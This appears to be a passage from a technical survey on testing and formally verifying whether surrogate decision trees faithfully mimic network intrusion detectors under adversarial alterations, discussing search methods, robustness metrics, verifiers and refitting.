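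- in a leaf labeled "harmless", look for the *highest*.

If the lowest score in an "attack" leaf is below the alert threshold, the search has found a hidden evasion. If the highest score in a "harmless" leaf is at or above the threshold, it has found a false weakness. The analyst repeats the search for every leaf that overlaps A(x).

Staying inside the leaf keeps the search from passing the inputs where the models disagree. In the packet-count example, the "attack" leaf ends at 41 packets, so a search for the lowest score can't continue to 35, where the models agree again. In the two-feature example, the search stays in the leaf where x₁ ≥ 0 and lowers x₂ until the detector's label changes.

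The number of trial inputs grows with the number of leaves a flow can reach. At 168 trial inputs per leaf, a flow that can reach ten leaves needs up to 1,680, and a thousand such flows need up to about 1.7 million. This is practical for a pruned tree and a fast detector. For a tree with hundreds of leaves, the analyst can begin with the leaves that require the smallest changes to x.

A perfect joint search would find every disagreement the other searches could find, because every input lies in some leaf. Real searches can get stuck, for instance at an input where every small change raises the score but a larger one would lower it. Starting from several points, including the inputs produced by the evasion and threshold searches, makes this less likely.

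### Lower bounds and empty searches

If the searches separate the two models on 300 of 1,000 attack flows, worst-case disagreement on those flows is at least 30 percent. It may be higher, because a flow on which every search failed can still have a disagreement somewhere in its allowed set. For the larger population that the flows represent, sampling error reduces the lower limit to about 27 percent at 95 percent confidence, if the flows are independent. The limit also depends on the allowed set, because a disagreement on an input that no attacker could send is not evidence of what an attacker could do.

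The analyst should count a flow once if any search separates the models on it. If two searches each succeed on 30 percent of flows, and those flows are all different, then the models can be separated on at least 60 percent of flows. Zaro instead scores each detector by the single most damaging attack and describes the result as "the worst case over the attacks we ran, not a certified bound". Combining the attacks flow by flow would have given an estimate at least as strict.

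A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. If it fails on all 1,000 flows, the earlier 3/n rule shows that this search would succeed on fewer than 0.3 percent of similar flows, but the rule does not limit how often a better search would succeed.

Analysts can test a search by planting a disagreement between the tree and the detector. They can shift one of the tree's thresholds by a small, known amount, or reverse the label of one small leaf, and run the search again. If the search misses a planted disagreement that flows can reach, then finding nothing on the original tree is only weak evidence that the tree matches the detector. Finding the planted disagreement gives analysts some reason to trust the search for disagreements of a similar size and shape.

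Zaro's work on tree ensembles shows how to follow up a search that finds almost nothing. SimBA evaded the random forest on only 0.2 percent of attack flows at the largest budget. Zaro increased the number of passes from two to five and then added the threshold search, but neither change found many more evasions. Only an exact solver, which can prove that no evasion exists within the budget, gave a conclusive result for nearly all the flows tested.

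### Three tampering tests as fidelity tests

Jacobs and colleagues altered traffic to check what their trees implied about three models. They measured how each model responded to the altered traffic but did not report how often the model and its tree agreed on it, so any figure for that agreement is an inference from their results.

The earlier experiment on the VPN classifier was a threshold-crossing test. By the tree's rules, changing bytes 43, 47 and 49 should have changed the label of every VPN sample, but the network's F1 stayed at 0.955. According to Jacobs and colleagues, those bytes had separated the classes because of a fault in the data. About 90 percent of the VPN samples lacked an Ethernet header, which shifted their contents. Byte 49 was the protocol number in those samples and part of a hardware address in the others.

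The published scores allow an estimate of the disagreement. When Jacobs and colleagues altered the first 128 bytes, the network's average precision, recall and F1 were 0.753, 0.555 and 0.398. These scores are consistent with averages weighted by class size and a test set that was 44.5 percent VPN traffic, nearly all of it mislabeled. Under that weighting, average recall is the share of all samples that the network labels correctly. With three bytes changed, average recall was 0.956, so the network mislabeled 4.4 percent of the samples. Even if those were all VPN samples, they would make up only a tenth of the VPN traffic. The tree and the network therefore disagreed on at least 90 percent of the altered VPN samples.

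The same calculation for the wider changes gives:

| Bytes changed | Share the network labels correctly | Minimum disagreement on VPN samples |
|---|---|---|
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.956 | 90% |
| 32 to 63 | 0.861 | 69% |
| 0 to 63 | 0.757 | 45% |
| 0 to 127 | 0.555 | 0% |

The last three rows assume that the tree still labels every altered VPN sample as non-VPN. If it does, the largest change is the worst test of fidelity, because the network, having lost its other clues, also mislabels the samples as non-VPN and so agrees with the tree again.

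**Heartbleed.** In this attack, a request with a false length makes a vulnerable server send back part of its memory. The tree labels a flow Heartbleed if the longest packet from the server exceeds about 12,000 bytes. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed flows with the original tool but closed each connection after the server had leaked its data. The longest server packets were about as large as before, so the flows still fit the tree's rule, but the random forest labeled none of them correctly. If all the new flows exceeded the tree's threshold, the two models disagreed on all 1,000.

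The cause is similar to the one in the two-feature example. In the training data, the attacker never closed the connection between requests, so every Heartbleed flow had a very large server packet and a very long total time between server packets. Either feature alone separated Heartbleed almost perfectly from other traffic. The tree used packet size, but the forest evidently also depended on the timing, or on something else that changed with it.

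Two details limit what an auditor can conclude. The forest distinguishes 13 kinds of attack, and Jacobs and colleagues do not report which wrong labels it assigned. Some of the flows may still have raised an alert as another kind of attack, so they would not have been hidden evasions. The timing feature describes traffic from the server as well, which Zaro's allowed set holds fixed. A search restricted to that set would have missed these flows, even though the attacker produced them just by closing a connection.

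The three-leaf tree for Kitsune, an anomaly detector, splits only on packet counts over recent time windows, which implies that a slower attack should get a lower anomaly score. Jacobs and colleagues made three slower versions of the recorded Mirai attack by spacing out the infected devices' address requests, with random limits of 10 to 50, 30 to 70 and 50 to 90 packets per second. Kitsune's scores fell with the packet rate, down to the range of benign traffic.

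The tree was therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the test doesn't show whether it predicted the scores. The tree can output only three values, and the alterations also produced unusually high scores for some benign packets, which Jacobs and colleagues could not fully explain. To measure fidelity, an analyst would run the tree on the same altered packets and compare its alerts with Kitsune's.

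A fourth check, on real campus traffic, also supports the tree. According to the tree, the model that reads packet-header bits had learned to recognize port scans by the absence of a second packet. Most port scans on the campus network had a second packet, and the model found only 14.3 percent of them.

Kumar and Thing repeated the packet-rate test on three other detectors. HELAD's tree relies heavily on packet counts, but HELAD's scores barely changed when the attack slowed. HorusEye's tree relies on packet sizes, but HorusEye's scores fell somewhat with the packet rate. ENIDrift's scores showed no clear pattern. The mismatches for HELAD and HorusEye are unsurprising because their trees had fidelity of zero or below on ordinary traffic. Kumar and Thing did not report the trees' outputs on the altered traffic either.

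### Robustness scores for extracted rules

*Genos* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) extracts rules from anomaly detectors so that network switches can apply them at full speed. Besides fidelity, it reports "robustness", the share of perturbed samples on which the rules and the detector give the same label. It compares its rules with Trustee, Mousika (which trains a decision tree to imitate a larger model) and the tree from Bastani, Kim and Bastani. The *Genos* rules score between 0.989 and 1.00 on robustness, and the paper reports that they have the highest fidelity of the four methods for every detector.

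This is a noise test, so a high score can't rule out a large worst-case disagreement. Suppose 1 percent of every flow's allowed set lies in the disagreement region. One random draw per flow would give a robustness of about 0.99, but an attacker could make the models disagree on every flow. The description also omits the size of the perturbations and the method for choosing them, so a reader can't tell how demanding the test was.

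The score may not even measure agreement. An earlier paper from the same group, Li, Li and colleagues, in *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction*, gives the same range of robustness scores on the same two data sets. It defines robustness differently, as the surrogate's ability to withstand small perturbations that leave the detector's prediction unchanged. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Ano2Rule*, extend the comparison to CIC-IoT, a data set of traffic from household devices. These are the scores for rules and trees that copy an autoencoder, with fidelity first and robustness second:

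| Method | CICIDS2017 | TON-IoT | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| rules by Li and colleagues | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| Bastani, Kim and Bastani tree | 0.53 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Trustee | 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.48 / 0.57 | 0.89 / 0.37 |
| distilled tree | 0.58 / 1.00 | 0.08 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 1.00 |

On TON-IoT, the distilled tree agrees with the autoencoder on 8 percent of flows but has a robustness of 1.00. This score must measure how often the tree keeps its own label, since a small perturbation could hardly have raised agreement from 8 to 100 percent. A tree with a single leaf would also score 1.00 by that measure, however badly it described the detector.

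The 2023 definition leaves out perturbations that change the detector's prediction, so it also excludes the most important errors. When an attacker turns a flow that the detector used to catch into a hidden evasion, the detector's label changes, and the definition would not count that flow.

*DeepAID* (2021), which explains individual alerts from anomaly detectors, takes a better approach by testing robustness to random noise and to an optimized attack separately. Its explanations are local, so its results don't apply to surrogate trees, but testing the two separately would be useful for surrogate trees too.

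Trustee's definition of robustness is unclear, but on either of two readings, small perturbations were enough to separate its tree from the autoencoder on more than half of the CIC-IoT flows. The tree agreed with the autoencoder on 88.65 percent of flows and had a robustness of 0.367. If robustness means agreement on the perturbed flows, the two models disagreed on 63 percent of them. If it means that the tree kept its label while the autoencoder's label stayed the same, the tree changed its label on 63 percent of flows. At most 11.35 percentage points of those changes could have corrected an earlier disagreement, so the models disagreed on at least 52 percent of the perturbed flows.

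The tree behind that figure was at a disadvantage. Trustee fits ordinary classification trees and needs examples of both labels, but the researchers gave every extraction method only harmless traffic because they wanted to explain detectors that had never seen an attack. The same column of results also seems to mix definitions of robustness. Rules combined from LIME explanations labeled almost everything an attack, which should make them very stable, but their robustness on CIC-IoT was only 0.11, close to their fidelity of 0.10.

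### A stable tree copying an unstable network

Zaro's study shows how differently detectors can respond to the same kind of attack. It compares a random forest, XGBoost (another tree ensemble), the 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer, a neural network that treats each feature as a separate token. Each detector has a threshold set to give false alarms on about 1 percent of harmless flows, and each catches at least 99.9 percent of unaltered attack flows. The attacker can change 42 of the 82 features, such as the number, size and timing of forward packets, but not features that describe only the server's replies. The table gives the percentage of attack flows detected at the largest budget, ε = 0.5:

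| Alteration | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random directions | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| PGD built on a separate network | 100.0 | 99.9 | 75.8 | 97.4 |
| PGD built on the detector itself | – | – | 22.0 | 82.4 |
| SimBA | 99.8 | 99.3 | 18.7 | 66.7 |
| search over the detector's thresholds | 99.3 | 99.2 | – | – |

In the row for PGD built on a separate network, the detectors can be compared directly because Zaro sent the same altered flows to all four. Before the alteration, the random forest and the 1D-CNN gave the same label to at least 99.9 percent of attack flows. Afterwards, the forest caught nearly all of them and the 1D-CNN caught 75.8 percent, so the two disagreed on about 24 percent. Zaro trained the forest on the true labels, so it is not a surrogate, but the result shows that a tree-based model and a neural network can agree almost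 perfectly on recorded attacks and still disagree on many altered ones.

A surrogate tree for the 1D-CNN could disagree with it much more often. SimBA, aimed at the network, changes the network's label on about 81 percent of attack flows. Suppose the tree matches the network on 99 percent of the unaltered flows, and the same attack changes the tree's label on 1 percent. The earlier inequality subtracts the tree's flip rate and the initial disagreement from the network's flip rate, so the two models would disagree on at least 81 − 1 − 1 = 79 percent of the altered flows, and nearly all of these would be hidden evasions.

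The result depends heavily on the perturbation budget ε. Zaro measures ε on a logarithmic scale and treats ε = 0.5, which multiplies a typical changeable feature by about five, as a stress test rather than a realistic attack. At ε = 0.2, which roughly doubles a typical feature, the 1D-CNN still catches 90.9 percent of flows under SimBA, and the same calculation gives a minimum disagreement of only about 7 percent.

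It also depends on whether the surrogate would be that stable. Zaro's stable models are ensembles of 100 or more trees trained on true labels, while a surrogate is a single tree trained on the network's labels. Zaro suggests, but hasn't tested, that the ensembles stay stable because many of their splits use server replies and control flags, which the attacker can't change. A surrogate could have similar splits, because CART may choose those features if they predict the network's labels well on recorded traffic, even when the network relies on something else. A tree that used only such features would never change its label under this attack, so it would miss every evasion. If the tree instead splits on features the attacker can change, its label may change along with the network's, and the inequality may give no useful lower limit.

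Zaro did not fit a surrogate to any of the detectors, and no published study appears to have directly measured how often a surrogate tree agrees with an intrusion detector on flows chosen by an attacker. Alzubi and Stahl, for example, assessed their 2026 system's explanations for plausibility, qualitative stability and fidelity, but not for agreement under attack. This would be simple to measure with Zaro's setup by fitting a tree to the 1D-CNN's labels, running it on the flows that SimBA has already altered, and counting the disagreements.

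## Proving how far the tree and the detector can disagree

Even if every search fails to find an input on which the tree and the detector disagree, a better search might find one. To rule that out, an analyst has to account for every version of a flow that an attacker could send, called the flow's allowed set. There are far too many to test one by one, but the tree gives the same output for every input in a leaf, so the analyst can check a limited number of boxes instead, one for each leaf. The difficulty of checking a box depends on the type of detector.

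### The largest gap between two models

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, study the largest gap between two models' outputs, which they call the *maximum deviation*:

max D(f(x), T(x)), over all x in C.

D measures the distance between two outputs, such as the absolute difference between two predicted probabilities. C is the *certification set*, which should contain every input the model might receive, however improbable. Wei and colleagues wanted to compare a new model with a *reference model* that experts already trust, such as an established credit-scoring formula. The calculation is the same when the two models are a detector and its surrogate tree.

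They compare scores because two labels can only be the same or different. The maximum difference between labels is 1 if the models disagree on at least one input in C, and 0 otherwise. For a small tree and a complicated detector, it will nearly always be 1. With scores, a maximum difference of 0.05 means that the tree's score is within 0.05 of the detector's on every input in C, while a maximum of 0.9 means that the tree's score is far from the detector's on at least one input.

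If the largest gap between the tree's score and the detector's is g, their labels can differ only on flows where the detector's score is within g of the alert threshold. A small g therefore limits disagreements to flows that the detector scores close to the threshold. The size of the gap on a single flow doesn't determine whether the labels differ. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 give different labels, while scores of 0.55 and 0.99 give the same one.

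Labels become informative again if the analyst checks one flow at a time. When C is the allowed set A(x), the maximum label disagreement is 1 if an attacker could alter x so that the tree and the detector label it differently, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values over many flows is the worst-case disagreement.

### A detector with three votes

Suppose a detector takes three features, each between 0 and 1. The detector is a forest of three trees with one split each. Tree i votes "attack" when xᵢ > 0.5, and the majority decides. The surrogate tree tests only whether x₁ > 0.5. In the recorded data, the three features always lie on the same side of 0.5, so the surrogate has a fidelity of 1 on this data.

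The three splits cut the space into eight cells. In the table, the detector's score is its share of "attack" votes, and the surrogate's score is 1 or 0. The last column gives the budget an attacker needs to move the flow (0.9, 0.7, 0.6) into each cell, where the budget is the most that any one feature can change.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Detector | Surrogate | Gap in scores | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
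| high, high, high | attack | attack | 0 | 0 |
| high, high, low | attack | attack | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| high, low, high | attack | attack | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| **high, low, low** | **harmless** | **attack** | **2/3** | **0.2** |
| **low, high, high** | **attack** | **harmless** | **2/3** | **0.4** |
| low, high, low | harmless | harmless | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| low, low, high | harmless | harmless | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| low, low, low | harmless | harmless | 0 | 0.4 |

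The tree and the detector assign different labels in two of the eight cells. To reach the nearer one, which contains hidden evasions, the attacker must lower x₂ from 0.7 to 0.5 and x₃ from 0.6 to 0.5. Because the table covers every possible input, this proves that the two models agree on everything an attacker with a budget below 0.2 can send in place of this flow.

The same reasoning works for any recorded flow. Let dᵢ be the distance between xᵢ and 0.5. The attacker can separate the models by moving x₁ across the threshold alone, or by moving both x₂ and x₃ across it, so the smallest sufficient budget is

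min(d₁, max(d₂, d₃)).

(A flow that starts below 0.5 needs slightly more, because a feature at exactly 0.5 still counts as low.) If the three features are always equal, this is their distance from 0.5.

### Two trees

If the detector is a single tree, the cells are the overlaps between its leaves and the surrogate's. Two leaves overlap when their ranges overlap on every feature. Both models are constant within an overlap, so Wei and colleagues compute the gap once for each overlapping pair and take the largest. A tree with L leaves and one with L₀ leaves have at most L × L₀ such pairs. To restrict the check to one flow, the analyst keeps only the pairs whose overlap contains part of that flow's allowed set.

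Few detectors are single trees, but the method also shows exactly what pruning changed. Jacobs and colleagues cut their Heartbleed tree from 450 branches to three, so the pruned and unpruned trees have at most 1,350 overlapping pairs of leaves. A computer could check these almost instantly and list every box in which pruning changed the label, including boxes with almost no recorded traffic.

Detectors that add up a separate contribution from each feature, such as logistic regression, are nearly as easy. Within a leaf's box, the lowest total is the sum of the lowest contributions, which the analyst can find one feature at a time. The highest total works the same way, so L₀ leaves require 2L₀ calculations. For example, the earlier detector outputs 1 when 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, with both features between −1 and 1, and the tree tests whether x₁ ≥ 0. In the leaf where x₁ ≥ 0, the lowest total is 2·0 −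 1 = −1, which is below zero, so the models disagree somewhere in that leaf.

### Forests and boosted trees

For an ensemble of K trees, a cell is the overlap of one leaf from each tree and one leaf from the surrogate. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) describes a precise method that explores all feasible combinations of paths through the trees. A forest of 100 trees with ten levels each has up to 1,024 leaves per tree, and so up to 1,024¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, though nearly all of them are empty.

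Wei and colleagues avoid listing them all by using a graph, an idea from a 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues. The graph has a node for every leaf of every tree, including the surrogate's, and a line between two nodes when their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap. A *clique* is a group of nodes in which every pair is connected, and a clique with one leaf from each of the K + 1 trees is a cell. The boxes in a clique share a common region because, on each feature, their ranges all overlap in pairs, so the highest of their lower ends lies below the lowest of their upper ends. In the three-vote example, the graph has eight nodes and eight cliques of four leaves, which are the eight cells in the table.

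The search builds a clique one tree at a time and keeps two bounds, adapted from work by Devos, Meert and Davis:

- Every complete clique is a real cell, so its gap is a *lower bound* on the maximum deviation.
- For an incomplete clique, the search picks from each remaining tree the leaf that would widen the gap most, as long as that leaf overlaps those already in the clique. The resulting gap is an *upper bound* on what any completion could reach.

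The search abandons any incomplete clique whose upper bound is no higher than the largest gap found so far. In the three-vote example, suppose the search starts with the surrogate's "attack" leaf, which has a score of 1. The first detector tree must also vote "attack", but the other two could vote "harmless", so the detector's score could be as low as 1/3 and the upper bound is 2/3. Completing the clique gives a real cell with that gap. The surrogate's other leaf also has an upper bound of 2/3, so the search can skip it and stop.

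The upper bound can be too high because the search doesn't check whether the leaves it picks from the remaining trees overlap one another. Suppose the third detector tree instead votes "attack" when x₂ ≤ 0.5. For any input, one of the last two trees now votes "attack", so the largest gap is 1/3. The first estimate would still be 2/3, because each of those trees has a "harmless" leaf.

An analyst can stop the search at any time and still have a valid range for the maximum, as long as the upper end covers every open branch. Wei and colleagues stopped after two hours. They found that complete cliques became harder to find as forests grew, which weakens the lower bound. The joint search described earlier can help if it finds an input with a large gap, because that gap is also a valid lower bound.

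Testing a single flow is usually much easier than finding the maximum over the whole space. The analyst can delete every leaf that doesn't overlap the allowed set, and with a small budget few leaves may remain. The search can also stop early, for example in an "attack" leaf of the surrogate once the lowest score the detector could give is at or above the alert threshold.

#### Mixed-integer programs

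A *mixed-integer program* is an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For a tree ensemble, each split becomes an unknown that is 0 or 1, depending on which side the input falls. Constraints keep these values consistent with each other (an input with at most 30 packets also has at most 40) and make each tree end in the leaf that its splits lead to. A general-purpose solver then either finds an input that the ensemble scores below the threshold or proves that none exists.

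Zaro applied this method, which Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph published in 2016, to a random forest and an XGBoost detector. The programs kept packet counts whole and each minimum no higher than the corresponding mean and maximum, which a box can't express. The results give a range for the share of attack flows that each detector would catch whatever the attacker did within the budget:

| Budget | Random forest | XGBoost |
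|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2 | 99.8 to 99.9% | 100.0% |
| ε = 0.5 | 98.8 to 99.3% | 99.3 to 99.7% |

The results are ranges because the solver couldn't settle every flow. Across all runs, it found 55 evasions that worked on the real detectors and left 49 flows undecided. An undecided flow counts as caught at the upper end of the range and as missed at the lower end. An analyst can report worst-case disagreement in the same way. If 700 of 1,000 flows have a proof of agreement, 250 have a confirmed disagreement and 50 are undecided, worst-case disagreement on the 1,000 flows is between 25 and 30 percent.

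Zaro tested only whether the detectors could be evaded. An analyst could use the same kind of solver to compare a detector with a surrogate, running the joint search on one leaf of the surrogate at a time.

For most of Zaro's flows, though, the analyst can check for disagreement from the tree alone. If the solver has proved that the forest flags everything in a flow's allowed set, a surrogate disagrees exactly when one of its "harmless" leaves contains an input from that set. At ε = 0.5, at least 98.8 percent of the tested flows meet this condition, so almost all the worst-case disagreement would come from instability in the surrogate.

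### Neural networks

A neural network doesn't divide its inputs into readable boxes, so the analyst uses the surrogate's leaves instead. Let A(x) be the set of inputs the attacker can send in place of a flow x. For each leaf B that overlaps A(x), the analyst checks whether the network outputs the leaf's label y for every input in both B and A(x). If A(x) is a box, the overlap is a box too. If the network outputs the leaf's label throughout every overlap, the two models agree on all of A(x).

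This is the standard question in neural network verification. Wei and colleagues left neural networks to future work, noting that verifiers handle a single model and in effect compare it with a constant. But the surrogate is constant inside each leaf, so a single-model verifier is enough there. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but that verifiers have improved rapidly in recent years.

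A small network shows how they work. It has one input x and the score

s = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network raises an alert when s ≥ 0, and the surrogate has an "attack" leaf that covers 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The first ReLU is at least 0 and the second is at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3. This doesn't rule out an evasion, but it doesn't establish one either, because no single x gives both of those extreme values.

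The verifier then splits the box in two. For x up to 0.5, the second ReLU is 0, so the score is at least 0.2. For x from 0.5 to 1, the first ReLU is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so the score is again at least 0.2. The network therefore raises an alert for every input in the leaf. Splitting a problem until the bounds settle each part is called *branch and bound*.

#### Current verifiers

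*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools still combine branch and bound with a refined version of such limits, in which each limit is a linear function of the inputs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding agent in two months, came second with 3,108.

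The networks in the safeNLP problem set are fairly close in size to a flow detector, with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. The verifier has 20 seconds to decide whether the label stays the same throughout a box. At that limit, checking 1,000 flows that each reach ten leaves would take at most 56 hours. Larger networks and wider boxes are harder to verify. Autoencoders are also harder because their anomaly score squares the reconstruction errors, so the verifier must support squares as well as ReLUs.

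Analysts could save work by checking each leaf once over its whole box instead of checking every flow. If the network's label stays the same throughout a leaf, the result covers every flow that can reach it. However, a leaf in 76 dimensions is a very large region. The competition includes problems that cover a network's entire input space, but in one such set, on safety certificates for control systems, that space has only two to six dimensions.

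Another set, LinearizeNN, is close to a fidelity test. It pairs a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway with a simpler model that approximates the network using a different linear formula in each region. The verifier must show that the network's output stays within a stated margin of each formula throughout its region. A surrogate tree that copies the detector's scores is a simpler case, with a constant in place of each formula.

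Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) also point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, a standard language for verification problems, that verifiers often treat a network's calculations as exact, while the deployed network rounds them. An analyst should run every reported disagreement through the deployed detector, and be cautious about a proof in which the score comes very close to the threshold.

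#### Verifying two models together

Some tools compare two networks directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes checking that the networks' scores always stay within ε of each other from checking that their labels always match. In general, either check is as hard as verifying a single network. The paper's tool, VeryDiff, tracks the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. In eight of nine comparisons, it was typically more than ten times as fast as earlier tools at checking scores.

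Direct comparison is of little use for a surrogate tree. Its speed depends on the two models having similar weights, as a network does before and after pruning, and a tree has no weights to match. Teuber and colleagues also found that it doesn't help verify that two networks give the same label, even when the networks are similar. A tree already splits the comparison into single-model problems, so checking it leaf by leaf is the better choice. Roy and colleagues have made direct comparison easier to express by allowing several networks in one problem, where analysts previously had to merge them into one model.

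### Detectors that only answer queries

A vendor may let an analyst send flows to a detector but not inspect it. The analyst can still read the surrogate tree, and it might seem that this should make a proof easier. Wei and colleagues found no such benefit. They consider how quickly the best gap found after q queries approaches the true maximum. If both models are hidden, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to

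(ln q / q)^(1/(v + 2)),

where v is larger when near-maximal gaps are spread over more of the space. The formula also requires the gap to change fairly smoothly. When both models are readable, the error has a better guarantee, but when only one is readable, the guarantee is the same as for two hidden models.

The uncertainty is about the detector, not the tree. Between any two inputs the analyst has tried, an unknown detector's score could fall below the threshold and rise again. Reading the tree helps the analyst choose which inputs to query, but it can't rule out such a drop.

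Even a guarantee that the score changes slowly may not be enough. Suppose the score changes so slowly that each query settles a box extending a quarter of the budget in every direction from the queried point. Covering the allowed set then takes four boxes along each feature, which for Zaro's 42 changeable features means 4⁴², or about 2 × 10²⁵ queries. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) proves a related result about the largest box in which a surrogate stays within a set error of the model. In the worst case, even approximating that box takes a number of queries that grows like the binomial coefficient of D and D/2, where D is the number of features. The coefficient is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30.

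Sampling can give a weaker guarantee. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) takes boxes from randomized trees and draws new inputs inside each one to test whether it is pure, meaning that all its inputs have the desired output. This can establish purity with high confidence but cannot prove it. By the earlier 3/n rule, if the tree and the detector agree on 300 uniform draws from a box, we can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on less than 1 percent of it, which can still be enough for an attacker. An auditor who needs a proof therefore has to obtain the detector or ask the vendor to run the verifier.

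### Inspecting the largest gaps

Wei and colleagues tried their method on data about incomes, mortgage applications and personal loans. They compared several types of model with an eight-leaf decision tree and measured the gap as the difference in predicted probability. The certification set consisted of boxes around the test records. They trained each tree on the true outcomes, so none was a surrogate, and we can infer little about intrusion detection from the sizes of the gaps. However, the researchers' way of interpreting the gaps still applies.

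The largest gaps between the tree and the other model had different causes. On the income data, the other model gave a low score to people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. This was probably an error, because people who report such losses usually have high incomes. On the mortgage data, the tree gave a low chance of approval to applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52 percent of their income, while the other model relied heavily on whether they had requested preapproval. An expert might well prefer the tree's predictions.

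A third gap arose because the tree was too coarse. It gave every applicant in one group a 0.652 probability of approval, while the other model rated the weakest members much lower. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might welcome this difference. They conclude that a large gap is a reason to investigate and not in itself a fault.

If a surrogate tree and the detector assign different labels to a flow that an attacker could send, the tree has failed to copy the detector on that flow. The analyst still has to inspect the flow to find out whether the detector made a mistake.

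The studies also show that a test set can understate the largest gap. For logistic regression and additive models, the largest gap was greater over the boxes than on the test records. For random forests, the search could often provide only an upper bound on the gap, but the bound was still informative. On the income data, the bound fell as the forest gained trees, possibly because averaging more trees makes the scores smoother.

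Some of the inputs behind the largest gaps were impossible or doubtful. On the income data, they included a female husband, although this contributed little to the gap. On the loan data, one had an annual income of $100 and a debt-to-income ratio of 999. Formulas link income, interest rate, installments and debt ratio, and Wei and colleagues couldn't tell whether the combination obeyed them. They warn that impossible inputs can make the maximum gap too large.

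Flow features are linked in the same way. When the input behind a large gap is impossible, the analyst can add the rule it breaks as a constraint and run the calculation again. The upper bound from the first run remains valid. Rules such as "the minimum can't exceed the mean" can be written directly into a mixed-integer program or a VNN-LIB 2.0 problem, if the tool supports them.

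## Extracting a tree that stays faithful under attack

Once a search or a solver has found inputs on which the surrogate tree and the detector disagree, the analyst can use them to fit a better tree. The analyst can also fit the tree against the worst case from the start, build a tree that copies the detector exactly (possible for some detectors), or make the detector itself more stable. All of these have drawbacks, usually a larger tree or lower fidelity on ordinary traffic.

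### Refitting on the disagreements

The simplest remedy is a loop in which the analyst searches the allowed sets of the training flows for inputs where the tree and the detector disagree, adds them to the training data with the detector's labels, refits the tree and searches again. Trustee also adds flows that its trees get wrong, but only as copies of recorded flows. The loop adds new inputs, which give CART more information about where the detector's label changes. In the earlier packet-count example, the recorded flows fit any threshold from 30 to 50, and CART set it at 40. Suppose a search finds that the detector labels a 45-packet flow harmless. With that row added, CART puts the threshold midway between 45 and 50, at 47.5, and the tree now matches a detector that flags flows of 48 or more packets.

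The label has to come from the detector. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) improves image-recognition networks by generating images that the network misclassifies and adding them to its training set with their correct labels. Correct labels don't suit a surrogate, which has to reproduce the detector's errors. The 45-packet flow is still an attack, so its correct label is "attack", which the tree already predicts. Adding the row with that label would reinforce the tree's disagreement with the detector.

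Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *AdvFunMatch* for image networks trained to copy other networks. They train the copy on "mismatched examples", the inputs near each training image on which the two networks' outputs differ most. In one of their examples, an ordinary adversarial image moves both networks away from the right answer in much the same way. They also note that several earlier methods match the copy's output on an altered image to the original network's output on the unaltered one. A surrogate trained that way would learn to ignore evasions.

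Comparing candidate trees with each other is an efficient way to find more inputs to query. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that either confirms that two trees give the same label everywhere or returns an input on which they differ. Trustee produces many candidates that may agree on every recorded flow. If the check finds an input that separates two of them, one query to the detector shows which tree is wrong there. For one tree that tests x₁ and another that tests x₂, the check would return an input on which the two features have opposite signs. McTavish and colleagues also keep the separating inputs and try each new tree on them before running another full check. An analyst can reuse old separating inputs in the same way to check quickly whether a refitted tree repeats an earlier mistake.

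#### Why disagreements reappear elsewhere

A tree of limited size may have no room for the correction. Take the earlier detector that outputs "attack" when 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, and a tree with a single split on x₁. If the search returns only hidden evasions, refitting moves the threshold to the right:

| Tree's threshold on x₁ | Hidden evasions | False weaknesses | Total disagreement |
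|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 25% |

At 0.5, the tree no longer hides any evasion, but it disagrees with the detector twice as often as before. An auditor who is mainly worried about missed attacks might accept the extra disagreement. Reducing both errors requires a tree with more leaves.

Adding a hundred rows to 2.8 million recorded flows will hardly affect CART's choice of splits near the top of the tree, and pruning may then remove the branches that fit those rows. The analyst can give the added rows more weight, as Wu and colleagues do with a parameter that sets the relative weight of unaltered and mismatched images in the training objective. More weight on the disagreements usually lowers fidelity on ordinary traffic.

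Removing the size limit doesn't solve the problem either, because a tree that fits every row perfectly may still disagree with the detector elsewhere, as *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) notes. The analyst should therefore test the refitted tree with a new search that starts from flows not used in the refitting.

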